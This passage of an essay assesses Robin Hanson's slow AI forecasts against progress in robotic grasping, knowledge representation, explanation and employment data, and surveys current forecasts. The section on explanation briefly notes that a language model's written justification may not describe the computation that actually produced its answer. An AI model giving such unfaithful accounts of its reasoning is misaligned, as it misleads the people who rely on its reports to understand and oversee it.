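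Simulation leaves out much of what makes grasping hard. Real objects bend, slip, stick together and block one another from view, and a camera can't measure their weight. A person can pull one sock out of a full laundry basket without looking. Robots with learned grasping pick up unfamiliar parcels in warehouses, where the lighting is good, the objects are mostly firm and somebody can clear up after a failure. They are still a long way from working in a stranger's kitchen, but progress since 1994 has probably covered more than 1.6% of the distance to human ability.

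Dollar's number was probably too low as a forecast, although he was right that people remain far ahead. He had also told Hanson that progress was speeding up, which was a reason to reject Hanson's assumption of a steady rate.

### Knowledge representation and explanation

The result for knowledge representation depends on whether we mean the method or the task. The method is to design formal languages in which people can write facts for a program to reason about. Cyc is the largest example, and its millions of assertions never produced the general understanding Lenat wanted. Shanahan's estimate of 10% in twenty years, or 17% by now, could easily be right for this kind of work, and might even be too high.

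Progress on the task itself, getting a machine to hold knowledge about the world and use it when needed, has been much faster. For cholera, MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic. Current language models, asked how to treat cholera, normally begin with replacing the lost fluids, although nobody typed in a rule about it. But GPT-5 failed at storing new long-term memories, and people can't correct a false belief in a language model by finding and editing the line that contains it, as MYCIN's programmers could.

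Explanation is ambiguous in the same way, and hand-written systems still have an advantage here. Husfeldt answered in 2017 that work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance. If the task is to explain a subject, such as why the sky is blue, language models can now do it for a child or a physicist and answer follow-up questions. That is clearly more than 0.8% of the way to what a human teacher can do.

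The harder task is for a system to explain its own decisions. MYCIN could list the rules behind a recommendation, and those were its actual reasons because the program used nothing else. A language model can write a sensible justification of its answer, but the same network generates that text, and it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. People also invent reasons for what they do, so a system could reach human level without being perfectly honest about its reasons. Still, when researchers gave up hand-written rules, they lost a reliable kind of explanation and had to look for a replacement. In this narrower field, Husfeldt's pessimism may have been justified, and progress since 1997 may even have been negative.

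### What produced the gains

Most of these gains came from learned systems, mainly neural networks trained on huge collections of text, images and recorded actions. In another comment on Jotto999's post, Zack M. Davis quoted Hanson's earlier prediction that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings", but the reverse happened. Davis also quoted Hanson's view that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. That question remains unsettled, but the idea now looks much less far-fetched.

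Davis warned against giving too much weight to such quotations. Choosing old statements afterwards and judging whose view fits events better is subjective, and almost anyone can find reasons why their own side wasn't surprised. The Cyc prediction is better evidence than most because Hanson said which of two things would happen first, and the other happened first.

Hand-coded work still contributes as part of mixed systems. Stockfish combines hand-written search with a learned evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a program for solving olympiad geometry problems, divides the work differently:

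1. A hand-written engine deduces everything it can from the facts given in the problem.
2. If it can't reach the conclusion, a language model suggests an extra point or line to add to the diagram.
3. The engine tries again with the addition, and the two repeat this until they find a proof or run out of time.

The learned part suggests steps, which is roughly what Dreyfus thought programs couldn't do, and the hand-written part makes sure that every step follows from earlier ones. Language models use other hand-coded tools in a similar way, including calculators, database searches and proof checkers. Lenat had wanted the hand-written part of such a system to supply common sense. In practice, the learned part supplies most of it, and the hand-written part does exact work that is easy to specify.

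Hanson was closer to the truth about how progress happens than about how fast it goes. Christiano observed in 2022 that most of the work in leading AI projects was engineering, that many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches, and that nobody had pulled far ahead of the basic formula. Results depended mostly on how much money a company was willing to bet. This fits Hanson's belief that a clever new design seldom puts one group far ahead. But it does not support a wait of centuries, because small improvements can add up quickly when companies pay for many at once.

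### Whether a change of method excuses the forecast

Hanson can reply that his 2012 estimate of a century or more was "at current rates of progress". In 2019 he also told AI Impacts that past experience stops being relevant if the regime changes. After 2012, researchers in most of these fields largely stopped writing rules and trained networks instead. If Hanson was estimating only the rate of progress in hand-coded AI, the rate of progress with trained networks can't prove him wrong.

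This defence works for hand-coded AI in the strict sense, meaning programs made of hand-written rules. Nobody has brought such a program anywhere near broad human-level ability, and doing so could well take centuries. Hardly anyone is still trying, so we will probably never find out how long it would take.

But Hanson was forecasting more than that. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defined usual AI as "hand-coded algorithms including statistics". This definition plausibly includes deep learning, because people write a neural network's training procedure by hand and the procedure is statistical. He applied it that way too. In the same post, which defended his book *The Age of Em*, he described people so impressed by recent demonstrations of usual AI that they expected it to reach human level within a decade or two. By the time he wrote the book, the most impressive demonstrations came from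 learned systems. He replied, as he usually did, that earlier demonstrations had been just as impressive for their time, and he did not treat the new ones as a different kind of AI.

Hanson's use of the estimate is even harder to reconcile with a narrow reading. *The Age of Em* assumes that brain emulations will arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, including learned systems, so a forecast limited to rule-writing can't support its premise. He took the veterans' answers as a forecast for every approach except emulation.

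In 2019 Hanson also thought that his own condition still held, although deep learning had been spreading for about seven years. If deep learning was a change of regime, he missed it while it was happening, and another forecaster using his method could miss the next one. Otherwise, progress under the old regime could be much faster than the veterans' answers suggested.

New methods weren't unusual before 2012 either. The field came to accept probability during Hanson's own career, for example, so the average past pace already includes some gains from new methods. Hanson could have argued that deep learning was just another new method and that its effects would average out. That would have been a proper outside view, but it would also have made his forecast unconditional, and the record in language and video would then count fully against it.

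A forecast that assumes methods stay the same becomes weak over such a long period. If there is a 2% chance each year that researchers adopt a method so different that the old pace no longer matters, the chance that this happens within fourteen years is 1 − 0.98^14, or about 25%. Within two hundred years it is about 98%, so a forecast that AI will take two hundred years if methods stay the same would rest on a condition with only a 2% chance of holding. Even at 0.5% a year, the condition would be more likely to fail than to hold. A forecaster can still use the linear date as one possible outcome, but needs a separate estimate for a change of method, which the veterans' answers don't include.

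### What Hanson has said since

Hanson kept his long view after chatbots became popular. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he wrote that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "in the next few centuries" that would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations or in "more alien forms". He again compared the current excitement with earlier booms.

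This forecast relies on the history of economic growth instead of the veterans' percentages. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson gives no rule for deciding when such a trend applies. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could wipe out humanity, we would work out the effects of the blast and ignore the fact that earlier economic transitions took longer than an explosion. We know to ignore the economic trend only because we have already thought about how bombs work. The post argues that we likewise have to think about how AI works before we can tell whether its arrival will resemble earlier transitions.

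Hanson replied that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates. That is a fair complaint if the critic wants to give a date, but it doesn't settle which trend to use. The history of AI gives a rate of progress per year, per thousandfold increase in computing power and per doubling of the economy, and these lead to very different dates. Anyone who prefers one of them is relying on a theory of what drives AI, even if the forecast is supposed to be an outside view.

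On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson discussed language models, the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60–90 years, and a pause in innovation that could last several centuries. He has argued elsewhere that falling birth rates will shrink the world's population and slow innovation. The 60–90 years therefore probably refer to the time left before such a pause rather than to when he expects human-level AI to arrive. On this view, if human-level AI is not developed by then, it could be delayed by centuries.

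In the same conversation, he said that test results don't sway him because he doesn't think chess or routine benchmarks predict how useful AI will be in the economy. He has also found that automation grows steadily while computing power grows exponentially. For these reasons, he would rather watch what happens to jobs.

### Jobs as a measure

In the 2019 interview Hanson described data from O*NET, an American database that divides work into about 800 kinds of job. Over twenty years, at irregular times, people rated each job from one to five by how automated it was. Hanson found that about 25 mundane characteristics of a job accounted for half of the differences in these ratings, and that their importance had hardly changed over the two decades. Becoming more automated had almost no effect on a job's wages or on the number of people doing it.

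Hanson proposed to keep following the ratings. If AI began to transform work, new job characteristics should start to predict which jobs machines take over, and the effects on pay and employment should grow. This method has advantages over asking researchers for a percentage. The raters judge something that exists, they don't need to imagine human-level ability, and a spectacular demonstration doesn't change their answers. However, the ratings don't distinguish AI from other machinery, so a better bottling machine raises the score just as a language model does, and Hanson said that most automation has nothing to do with AI research.

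In Overcoming Bias' *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson also argued that software able to take over many more jobs would greatly increase the demand for computers. Computer and electronic hardware made up 2.3% of the American economy in 1997 and 1.56% in 2012. He offered odds of 20 to 1 that the share wouldn't rise above 5% by 2025, and at the time of writing no one had accepted the bet.

He would almost certainly have won. Five per cent of the American economy was about $1.5 trillion in 2025, more than the whole world was investing in AI. So although his estimate for language was far too low, he was probably right about the size of the computer industry over much the same period. This was partly because the share had to more than triple for him to lose, and AI could become very capable before that happened.

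In Persuasion's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano says that translation seems like a solved problem, yet the amount of translation work hasn't dropped. He doesn't see large falls in employment among customer service agents or computer programmers either. He still expects the effects of AI to be huge, perhaps as large as those of the industrial revolution, but thinks that slow steps will hold them back. For instance, however many cancer drugs someone invents with AI, testing them would still take years of clinical trials.

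Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement across the workforce. Hanson wanted to look for this sort of departure from trend, but this one concerns a single age group, and employers can have other reasons for hiring fewer beginners.

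Tests on whole pieces of work also show a large remaining gap. MIT FutureTech reported in April 2026 that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That success rate resembles the veterans' answers, and it shows that results on short language tasks can overstate what AI can do. But a project succeeds only if all its parts do. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each one right 74% of the time, it will complete about 5% of such projects (0.74^10). At 95% per step, it will complete about 60%. The completion rate can therefore stay low while AI improves a lot at individual steps, and then rise quickly.

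Researchers disagree about whether abilities arrive so suddenly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech says its own research overturns this view. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member tried a more direct method, setting AI agents to work on three tasks that people there had done and arguing that benchmarks all run into similar limits. One person's judgement of three tasks can't produce a national statistic, but it can show which part of a job the agents fail at.

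For Hanson's purposes, the biggest problem with job data is that they lag behind what machines can do. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* gives the example of electricity, which took decades to have its full effect because businesses first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. If firms need ten or twenty years to reorganise around a new tool, the jobs of 2026 mostly reflect what machines could do between 2006 and 2016. Job data are therefore a poor guide to how close machines are to human ability, though they are a good guide to when people will lose work.

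### Current forecasts

Most current forecasts give dates years or decades away, and they often separate what AI can do from its effect on jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who once criticised Hanson's informal survey, estimates the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives an even chance that it will take at least another ten years for AI to actually do half of them. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in late 2024 gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2042, while Hanson's last clear median was about 2150. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025,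 and that several then moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that within a decade AI would be ready to take over, or even heavily aid, only about 5% of jobs. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 conference talk, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.
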